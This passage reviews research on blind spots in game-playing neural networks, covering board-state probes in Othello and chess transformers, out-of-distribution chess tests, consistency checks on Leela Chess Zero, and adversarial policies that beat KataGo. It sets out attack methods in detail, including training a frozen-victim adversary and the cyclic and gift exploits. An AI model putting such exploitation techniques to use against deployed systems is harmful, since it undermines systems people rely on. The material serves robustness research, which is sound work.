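Balogh and Jelasity's most technical argument compares the directions of two gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase an error fastest. They calculated one for the model's error in predicting the next token and another for the probe's error in reading the board. They compared the two using cosine distance, 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the gradients, so a value of 1 means they are at right angles.

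The averages for the 24 models ranged from 0.966 to 1.000. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that predicting moves and reading the board rely on independent parts of the activations.

A right angle between the gradients of the next-token error and the probe's error is only weak evidence that a model doesn't use its internal board to choose moves. In a space with 768 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. A small angle would therefore have been good evidence of a connection. But the two gradients could easily point in different directions even in a model that used its board for every move, because the next-token error depends on which of several reasonable moves a player happened to choose, while the probe's error depends on which squares are hardest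 to predict.

The next-token Lichess model's average of 0.966 may indicate a slight connection, since chance overlaps should largely cancel out over 10,000 games. To interpret the figures properly, researchers would need the same measurement from a model whose moves are known to depend on its board.

### Othello-GPT as a collection of local rules

Othello-GPT must calculate the board by some more parallel method than updating it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for every move to update the board that way, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

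In 2024, researchers examined Othello-GPT's individual neurons and proposed that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", a set of rules that each apply to a small part of the board. They presented this as their best guess and could not rule out that the model had also learned a single general procedure. Balogh and Jelasity cite this work as evidence that the model's internal board is fragmented.

One of the neurons studied follows the rule that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is correct whenever the new disc captures B4 and C4 by trapping them between A4 and the player's own disc on D4.

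The rule fails when the capture happens elsewhere. Suppose White plays A4 and captures a black disc on B5, with a white disc beyond it on C6. In row 4, the discs on B4, C4, D4 and E4 are all black and F4 is empty, so no disc in the row changes colour. The rule still pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards White. The researchers found that other parts of the network corrected this neuron's mistakes in later layers.

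Researchers found 610 neurons later in the network that respond almost exactly when the board contains a pattern that makes a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and the neurons covered about 91% of them under a looser standard. The model does not necessarily miss the remaining 9%, because several weaker neurons might detect a pattern together.

Local rules can be reliable if they cover every case, as the small logical checks in a computer's adding circuits do. But training only encourages a network to cover the cases that appear in its games. A blind spot could result if a rare board makes several rules fail together, or if the correction comes after the model has chosen its move. The group suggested that rare cases of this kind might explain Othello-GPT's occasional illegal moves, but it did not check this.

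### Whether the findings conflict

The edits worked in the middle layers, where later layers could still use the board, whereas Balogh and Jelasity analysed the model's state after the last layer. Only one multiplication remains at that point before the model outputs its probabilities, and it can't check whether a bishop's path is clear. A board recorded there may be left over from earlier calculation, or it may be a by-product of training the probe and the model together.

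Their probes' task was also harder, because it required labeling pieces as white or black instead of "mine" or "yours". The probes read the activations only at the end of a complete move, when the model chooses the starting square of the next one. The model chooses the destination one token later, so the analysis did not examine the step at which a piece moves in the wrong direction or through another piece.

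The account based on local rules could explain how both sets of results are true. If a middle layer contains a wrong board, the model may choose an illegal move from it before later layers correct the error. A probe on the last layer would then find an accurate board even though the model chose an illegal move, as Balogh and Jelasity report. This is only a possibility, because they did not publish probe results for the middle layers.

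Edits to a model's internal board show that the board influences moves in typical positions, though even there about 8% of the edited Chess-GPT model's moves were illegal on the altered board. An adversary looks for exceptional positions, where a model might rely on a shortcut or on a badly reconstructed board. Results from typical positions can't show which happens under attack.

In the 2026 preprint, most of the model's illegal moves came immediately after a pawn promotion, which is rare in the training games. Edits to remove a black queen were also least successful on White's back rank, where black pawns promote. Both results are consistent with the model representing newly promoted pieces poorly. If so, a human opponent could recognise promotion as a weakness and aim for it, although a player who can promote a pawn is often winning anyway.

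Balogh and Jelasity's published models would allow a direct test. Researchers could stop each successful attack just before the illegal move and read the model's internal board at every layer. If the middle layers contained a wrong board on which the move was legal, researchers could correct the wrong square and have the model choose again. A legal move would then show that the wrong board had caused the illegal one. If the middle layers contained the correct board, the fault would lie in how the model uses it.

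## Chess networks that are shown the board

A chess network that is shown the board doesn't have to reconstruct the position from the moves, so its failures must have other causes. Researchers have found rare illegal moves, missed wins and inconsistent judgements in these networks. Tracking the board accurately would therefore probably not remove every blind spot from a model trained on move sequences.

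### A strong network without look-ahead search

Most chess programs choose a move by *look-ahead search*, which examines many possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a transformer could play without it. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion examples. Their largest model, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

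The model reads a FEN string, a standard line of text giving the contents of the squares, the player to move, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against bots. To explain the gap, they suggest that people resign lost positions while bots play on, that the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and that bots may punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

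This model can't play an illegal move, because other software supplies the list of legal ones. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version to predict Stockfish's best move directly and tested it without the list, on three sets of 1,000 positions. Given the whole board, it chose a legal move in 100% of opening positions, but only 99.6% of puzzles and 99.5% of ordinary test positions.

The main model also had two weaknesses because its input was a single position. A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the model couldn't detect this because a FEN string doesn't list earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues reduced the problem by assigning a 50% chance of winning to any move that would complete a repetition. The model still couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

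The second weakness appeared in winning positions. The training data scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. In one game, a smaller model of the same kind, with 9 million parameters, could force mate in three moves but chose a line that took five, and it did not retain that plan at the next turn. A model that keeps delaying mate in this way can draw or even lose. To address this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish pick the move when the model's top five moves all scored above 99%.

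The game record given to a move-sequence model contains every earlier position and the model's own previous moves, which a network shown only the current board lacks. Ruoss and colleagues also mention that opponents might learn to beat a deterministic player through repeated games, a weakness that move-sequence models share. To prevent this, they added some randomness to their model's first five moves on Lichess.

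### Positions unlike the training games

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move without giving it a list of legal moves. Before training, they removed the 0.43% of positions that can arise only through pawn promotion. In these positions, a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on these positions and on stranger ones.

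| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Starting positions shuffled without restrictions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
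| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Each set contained 1,000 positions, except for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns and has 959 non-standard starting positions. The positions with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops are the most relevant to blind spots because they can occur in a normal game. In the ones taken from actual games, the model made an illegal move 2.4 to 2.8% of the time, compared with none in 1,000 familiar game positions.

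All four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a *pinned* piece, one that shields its own king from attack. In one puzzle, the model tried to checkmate with Black's queen, but moving it would have exposed Black's king to White's queen. The error rate was 1.2% across the 342 cases with a pinned piece on the board. Toshniwal and colleagues' move-sequence model also made some of its most persistent errors by leaving its king open to attack. The puzzle results suggest that a model can make such errors without losing track of the board, because the rule involves several pieces at once.

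In full games of standard chess, 99.92% of the model's moves were legal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that promotions may explain the illegal moves, since 0.29% of the positions the model faced were of the kinds missing from its training. But to account for all the illegal moves, the model would have had to fail in about 28% of those positions, ten times its error rate in the tests. Most of the illegal moves therefore probably came from familiar kinds of position. The model's perfect score on 1,000 familiar game positions is consistent with this, because a model that makes one illegal move in 1,250 has a 45% chance of making none in 1,000.

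### Legal play and good play on strange boards

How often a model matches Stockfish's choice is an imperfect measure of move quality. Each puzzle has only one good move, so the small drop from 70.5% to 67.7% is good evidence that the model still found strong moves with unfamiliar sets of pieces. The larger drop in game positions is harder to interpret, because a player with an extra queen often has many ways to win.

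The Chess960 results show more clearly that the model relied on familiar moves. It opened with the pawn moves d2d4 or c2c4 in 695 of the 959 starting positions, while Stockfish did so in 267. Every one- or two-square pawn advance is legal in a starting position, so the model's 34 illegal moves must have involved other pieces. They may have included knight moves from squares where knights start in standard chess.

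Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play 500 games of each variant against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so bad opening moves can't explain the lower score. On Lichess, the model's ratings were similar in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). But Lichess rates the variants separately, and the model played people in 14% of its standard games and 57% of its Chess960 games, so the similar ratings are weak evidence that it plays both equally well.

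The model did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. It scored 15% against a version of Stockfish adapted to chess variants. Its moves were legal 94.7% of the time as White and 97.2% as Black. The later conference version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026), describes the model's rule-following as robust but its strategic reasoning as more limited.

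Repetition was a problem for this model too. It drew 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess, compared with 5% against the weakened Stockfish versions. Mészáros and colleagues attribute this to opponents repeating positions, which the model can't detect. A losing opponent could probably exploit this weakness by repeating positions on purpose to get a draw.

Some of these tests would suit a move-sequence model. Games in which a player gets a third queen are recorded like any others, so researchers could leave them out of the training set and test the model on them. Chess960 and Horde are harder to test because a list of moves doesn't give the starting position. Researchers would have to put that position at the start of each record and train the model on that format, or else edit the model's internal representation of the board, as Li and colleagues did in Othello to test boards that no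 legal game can reach.

### Training on puzzles or on engine games

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) reports that a board-reading model made illegal moves much more often. Tang trained three versions of KinGPT, a small 25-million-parameter transformer that reads a position as text and writes the best move one character at a time. The versions differed mainly in their training positions. He tested them on 600 positions from puzzles with a forced mate in one, two or three moves.

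| Source of training positions | Number of positions | Characters processed in training | Legal moves | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess puzzles | 13,341,057 | 500 billion | 98.5% | 81.7% |
| Games between versions of Stockfish | 54,681 | 25 billion | 28.3% | 2.2% |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 500 billion | 99.5% | 84.6% |

Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training set is a dominant factor in whether such a model moves legally. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the puzzle collection is also 244 times as large as the engine-game set. If a position and its move take about 75 characters, the puzzle model processed each example roughly 500 times and the engine-game model roughly 6,000 times. The engine-game model therefore probably memorised much of its small training set. Ruoss and colleagues found that models with at least 7 million parameters overfitted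 (learned the training examples at the expense of new ones) when trained on about 590,000 positions, more than ten times as many as in Tang's engine-game set.

The test also favours the puzzle model, because its training set contained many similar puzzles. A fairer experiment would train one model on 54,681 puzzles and another on 54,681 engine-game positions, then test each on both kinds of position. The results from the model trained on both sources are inconclusive, because engine games made up only 0.4% of its positions. Its illegal moves fell only from about nine to about three.

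Researchers could run the same comparison on move-sequence models, because Lichess puzzles come from real games and so have move records. They would need to train the models to predict only the puzzle move, since most moves in the records are ordinary opening and middlegame moves.

### Consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero

It is easy to check whether a move is legal, but judging whether a very strong program has chosen a bad move normally requires a stronger program. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids this requirement by comparing a program's evaluations of related positions. If two positions must have the same value but the program evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

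Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with look-ahead search. It gives each position *s* a value *v(s)* between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win, from the point of view of the player to move. They used four checks:

- **Board transformations:** In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should leave *v(s)* unchanged.
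- **Position mirroring:** Exchanging the two players' positions, including whose turn it is, should also leave *v(s)* unchanged.
- **Forced moves:** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result. Since the other player is then to move, the new value should be −*v(s)*.
- **Recommended moves:** After the program's own preferred move, the new value should also be close to −*v(s)*, because *v(s)* is meant to assume the best play by both sides.

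The board transformations used 200,000 random positions in which both players had the same four pieces. The other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. For each evaluation, Leela's look-ahead search covered 400 positions. The table shows how often the values differed by more than a given amount, and the approximate number of failures at the largest amount.

| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
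|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% (180) |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% (120) |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% (40) |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% (under 40) |

A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, so these disagreements are serious, but they are rare. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could force checkmate. The second search began one move later, which probably let it reach the mate.

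The rook move would lose Leela the game. Evaluating a rotated board differently is only an inconsistency, and an opponent can't rotate the board during play. At least one of the evaluations must be wrong, but the error might not affect Leela's choice of move.

Leela was more consistent when it searched more positions. When it used its network's evaluation of a single position, 3.2% of recommended moves changed the value by more than 0.5. The rate fell to 0.03% with 400 positions and to below 0.01% with 1,600. The single-position result is the closest comparison for a move-sequence model, which normally plays without look-ahead search. Fluri and colleagues also found failures of all four kinds in Stockfish, which searches differently.

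### Random and adversarial search for failures

Fluri and colleagues found these failures by testing large numbers of positions. For the board transformations, they also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the most promising candidates:

1. Generate 1,000 random positions and measure how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board is rotated by 180°.
2. Select positions with large changes.
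3. Exchange pieces between pairs of selected positions, then make a small random alteration to each, such as moving or replacing a piece.
4. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then restart with new random positions until 50,000 have been tested.

Each method tested the same number of positions, with Leela examining 1,600 positions per evaluation. The genetic algorithm ran three times.

| Difference in value | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
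|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| Over 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Over 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Over 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The genetic algorithm found fewer small differences but four to ten times as many above 0.5. In Balogh and Jelasity's attacks on move-sequence models, searching specifically for failures had a similar advantage. The genetic algorithm's counts may overstate the variety of failures because it produces many variants of the same successful position. It could also place pieces freely, whereas an opponent has to reach a position through legal moves against the program's replies.

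### Consistency checks on a move record

A move-sequence model doesn't evaluate positions, so these checks would need a different measure. The forced-move check would need the least change. If only one move is legal, the model should give it nearly all the probability, and researchers can test this directly on ordinary game records. A failure would show a problem with legality, not just an inconsistent judgement.

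The recommended-move check also keeps the record natural, since it only adds the model's own move to the end. To obtain a value, researchers could train a probe to predict the game's result from the model's activations, much as Karvonen did for player skill, or have the model play many games from each position and count the results. Both methods add their own errors, so small differences would mean little.

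Mirrored positions are the hardest to test because White always moves first, so most of them can't be reached by a natural sequence of moves. For example, the mirror of the position after 1. e4 has a black pawn on e5, every white piece on its starting square, and White to move. One way to reach it is 1. Nf3 e6 2. Ng1 e5, in which White moves a knight out and back while Black advances a pawn two squares in two moves.

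No strong player would choose these moves, so the record looks like a game between beginners, as Karvonen's random openings did. A model trained on human games might predict a different reply for that reason, and not because it evaluates the mirrored position differently. A fairer comparison would reach the original position by an equally odd route, such as 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Ng1 Ng8 3. e4. Models trained on random games should have less trouble with such records, since their training games contain many pointless moves.

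Othello is much better suited to this check. Its starting position is symmetric across both long diagonals, so reflecting every move of a legal game across one of them produces another legal game. Researchers could give Othello-GPT both games and check whether its predicted moves are reflections of each other, without constructing artificial records or estimating the value of a position.

### Winning moves that the network finds and then rejects

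A consistency check shows that an evaluation is wrong but not what went wrong inside the network. Two studies examine how Leela's network chooses a move when it is used without look-ahead search. The network has 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a chess-playing network represents future moves internally. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a smaller network did not. In each puzzle, they replaced the activations on a single square with those from a slightly altered board and measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct first move. The square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations at layer 10 reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability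 of 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify that second move with 92% accuracy.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to test whether the network always plays the solution it finds in this way. This technique switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and converts the remaining activations into move probabilities, which shows the move the network would play if its calculation stopped there. In some puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another.

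A middle layer could pick the right move by luck, so the researchers applied Jenner and colleagues' methods to 8,648 difficult forgotten puzzles. They used only puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The results resembled those for solved puzzles. The landing square of the player's second move again had a large effect, and a probe identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last part of the final layer.

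In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own evaluation also gave the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. Leela's network learns to predict which moves its look-ahead search examines most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the correct move, so the training method was not at fault.

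In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Among the 8,648 difficult cases, the correct move gave check in 76.9% and the puzzle ended in checkmate in 45.6%, but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of the cases. Sacrifices appeared in 87.3% of this difficult set, though that share may be inflated because the selection excluded puzzles that a weaker network could solve.

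### Whether caution causes the rejection

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the final layers favour safe moves because these are usually better in ordinary games. To test this, they changed the activations at one of the last layers so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the difficult forgotten puzzles. On the general set, it solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

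This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the change also helped on puzzles that no layer had solved before. With the change, the network solved 34.4% of those puzzles, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Puzzles often reward aggressive moves, so a more aggressive network should solve more of them whether or not a layer had already found the solution. The reported rates also imply that only about 450 of the roughly 1,140 unsolved puzzles were forgotten, so in most of the network's failures on this set, no layer favoured the whole solution.

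An opponent would struggle to exploit this weakness. In most of these positions the network misses a win, so the opponent would have to enter a losing position and rely on the network missing the right move. Full look-ahead search also finds the solutions to forgotten puzzles if it examines enough positions. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a model without search can't correct itself this way, so rejecting a solution would directly affect its play.

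The logit lens is easy to apply to a move-sequence model because researchers developed it for language models of this type. The main complication is that these models often write a move in several parts. With UCI notation, the lens would first show the preferred starting square at each layer, and researchers would have to add that square to the move record to see the preferred destination. Jenner and colleagues' experiments would need more adaptation, because a move-sequence model has no separate activations for each square and an altered board has no matching move record. Researchers could instead edit the model's internal representation of the board and test whether the change affects its prediction several moves later.

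A rejected winning move would also be harder to interpret in a model trained on human games, because the model may be correctly imitating players who would miss the sacrifice. Balogh and Jelasity's next-token model trained on Stockfish games would be better to test, provided that it plays White, as Stockfish did in those games.

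## Go programs beaten by trained opponents

Chess networks that are given the board position rarely fail. An opponent would struggle to steer a game towards most of their weak positions, but trained opponents have done so in Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that a trained adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games, and that all of KataGo's losing moves were legal.

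### Liberties, captures and rings

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

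A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Groups without two eyes often end up in a race, in which each player tries to fill the other's liberties first.

Suppose a white group closes into a ring around some black stones, and other black stones surround the ring from outside. White can usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it. If White plays elsewhere for too long, Black fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole group. The group may contain dozens of stones, and losing it may decide the game.

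### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network reads the board along with the most recent moves. It outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the player's chance of winning. Look-ahead search then explores likely continuations, adding one position to its tree at each visit. In the standard form of this search, the program decides which move *a* to explore next by taking the highest value of

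*Q(a)* + *c* · *P(a)* · √*N* / (1 + *n(a)*)

where *Q(a)* is the average estimate of the chance of winning found after *a* so far, *P(a)* is the network's probability for *a*, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n(a)* is the number spent on *a*, and *c* is a constant. The second term makes the search try moves that it has neglected, but only in proportion to the network's opinion of them. If the network gives the right move a probability of 0.1% and *c* is 1, the term is worth 0.007 after 50 visits and 0.064 after 4,096. The search may therefore hardly look at the move. If the network also misjudges the positions that follow, the search has to get close to the actual capture before it discovers the mistake.

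KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusts its move probabilities to match the results of its search, and its estimates of who will win to match who won. Positions that rarely arise in these games therefore have little effect on either.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022. They assumed that an attacker can run the network on any position but can't read its weights. Their method works as follows:

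1. Freeze the victim, so that it learns nothing during the attack.
2. Give the adversary a much smaller network with random weights.
3. Let the two play each other, and train the adversary only on the turns where it was to move, so that it learns to beat the victim and not to imitate it.
4. When the adversary searches ahead, use the victim's own network to predict the victim's replies.
5. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the adversary wins often enough, replace the victim with a later version or give it more visits.

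In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. Predicting replies this way would be badly wrong for an adversary playing a different program. The adversary therefore usually predicts the victim's moves from the victim's network, without simulating its search. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating the victim's full search, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits in that search.

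An adversary that starts as a random network loses almost every game, even against a weak version of KataGo. It can still learn from these losses because, under KataGo's training method, it also learns to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game.

Unlike Balogh and Jelasity's oracle, this adversary learns from earlier games, so it can develop a plan that takes a hundred or more moves.

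### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days on a single V100 GPU, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The attack relied on the scoring rules. At the end of a game, human players normally agree to remove stones that cannot escape capture. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer programs use, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area scores for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with KataGo's area worth almost nothing.

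Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that KataGo would have won these games under the usual way of judging them. KataGo had trained and was playing under the Tromp-Taylor rules, so the pass was a real mistake, but it is weak evidence of how well the program understands Go. Wang and colleagues easily prevented it by forbidding the victim to pass while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

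### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a weakness that does not depend on scoring. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. In one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a large group in the centre, and KataGo surrounds it, forming the ring.

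The table shows the adversary's win rate when it used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Patched against passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. With only 50 games, the last two figures could each be wrong by more than ten percentage points, but the decline from 4,096 visits is clear. More search helps, but not enough to make KataGo safe in practice. The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 positions, so it doesn't appear to win by looking further ahead.

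This attack took much more computing than the first. It used 2,223 V100 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

For most of a typical game against the adversary, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%. Often the estimate drops only one move before the adversary captures KataGo's group. In a game at 4,096 visits described in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate was 91% at move 248 and below 1% at move 250. It then went back above 99%, fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and fell again at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move.

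People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The ring is therefore a blind spot that an opponent can exploit without access to the network or a memorised sequence of moves.

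### An adversary that loses to amateurs

A program can beat KataGo simply by being stronger, so a win alone does not reveal a blind spot. An attacker could get such a program by training KataGo for longer or giving it more time per move. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

The adversary's wins must come from something particular to KataGo. If it won by playing better Go than KataGo, it would also easily beat the amateurs. It loses to them because its strategy is poor against anyone who defends the ring correctly.

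The circle also challenges a common hope about self-play, because KataGo's defeats show that a very strong program can still lose to a very weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who only learns to beat the latest opponent can go round in circles forever. Some researchers had argued that this happens less in games like Go as players become stronger, because a stronger player tends to beat all weaker ones. Self-play probably removed the weaknesses that KataGo's own style of play often exposed, leaving those it rarely exposes.

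### Adding stones that should not matter

Lan and colleagues looked for weak positions without training an opponent. They took a position from a recorded game, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program now misjudged the position or chose a losing move.

In one example, KataGo has Black and searches 50 positions. It correctly plays E1, which kills a group of white stones. Lan and colleagues then add stones at B19 and P1, far from the fight. KataGo now plays E11 to save four black stones and lets the larger white group live, a mistake that even amateurs can see.

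The method depends on showing that the added stones really don't matter. Lan and colleagues used a stronger player as an examiner, namely KataGo with 800 visits. They call a stone meaningless if adding it is worth no more than passing:

|*V(s)* − *V(s + a)*| ≤ 0.1

Here *V* is the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning, and *s + a* is position *s* with the stone *a* added and the same player to move. The examiner must also give the final position nearly the same value as the original. Both stones must lie inside territory that one player already controls, which makes them easier for people to check.

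The added stones might also mislead the examiner, because it uses the same kind of network. To guard against this, Lan and colleagues also made it evaluate the position after the move that was best on the original board, and used the higher of the two values. They showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players. The amateurs quickly agreed that the stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and accepted the remaining 10% after longer thought and discussion.

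Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions to test, and running the examiner on all of them would have taken far too long, so Lan and colleagues filtered them first. If the stones change the true value by at most 0.1 and the program's estimate is wrong by at least 0.5, that estimate must differ from the examiner's value for the original position by at least 0.4. The examiner has already calculated the original value, so only the program under test has to evaluate each new position. Discarding positions with a difference below 0.4 eliminated more than 99% of candidates.

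Researchers tested the networks of four Go programs without search on 99 games. By adding up to two stones, they found a losing move in 92 to 97% of games, depending on the program, and a seriously wrong evaluation in 98 to 100%. They then tested KataGo with some search on 19 of the games.

| KataGo's visits | Games with an evaluation wrong by at least 50 points | Games with a move that costs at least 50 points |
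|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The points are percentage points in the chance of winning. Lan and colleagues write in their summary that KataGo with 50 visits plays a losing move in 58% of games, but in their results 58% is the rate for wrong evaluations and 68% is the rate for losing moves.

An attack counts as successful if even one of a game's many altered positions fools the program, so these figures do not mean that two random stones would usually fool it. The errors were also less obvious when programs used search. The amateurs, shown the correct move as a hint, recognised all the bad moves by networks playing alone, but only 70% of those by programs that searched.

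Many of the errors came from the networks' reliance on the last move. In the example above, even the network without search finds E1 if the record gives E3 as White's last move. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over two orders of the same moves, the success rate fell from 84% to 58% for the one-stone attack and from 100% to 89% for the two-stone attack. So even a network that receives the board position as input can evaluate the same position differently depending on how the game reached it.

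Wang and colleagues criticise the approach because the added stones make it look as though KataGo had just chosen a pointless move, which it normally wouldn't. They also point out that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have much easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. Their method finds blind spots quickly, but it doesn't show that an opponent can exploit them.

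### Repairing KataGo

KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring already under attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the resulting network won 94.1% of games against the old adversary, even without search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. It recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued this work with newer networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

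| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repair | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
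| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The first row gives 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, since no later cyclic adversary matched the original's 97% win rate, but progress was not steady. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training games. The May network still lost more often to its new cyclic adversary than the December network had to an earlier one, even though the new adversary had less training in total. The new adversary won by building larger, more oblong rings.

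These variations hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could almost always defend against the cyclic attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

### The gift attack

To encourage new strategies, Tseng and colleagues started another adversary from an early version that had not yet discovered rings. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit.

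The trick uses the *superko* rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier board. The simplest form of the trick involves three points in a row, *p*, *q* and *r*, with a KataGo stone on *q* and the other two points empty.

1. KataGo plays *p*. Its two stones now have a single liberty, at *r*.
2. The adversary plays *r* and captures both.
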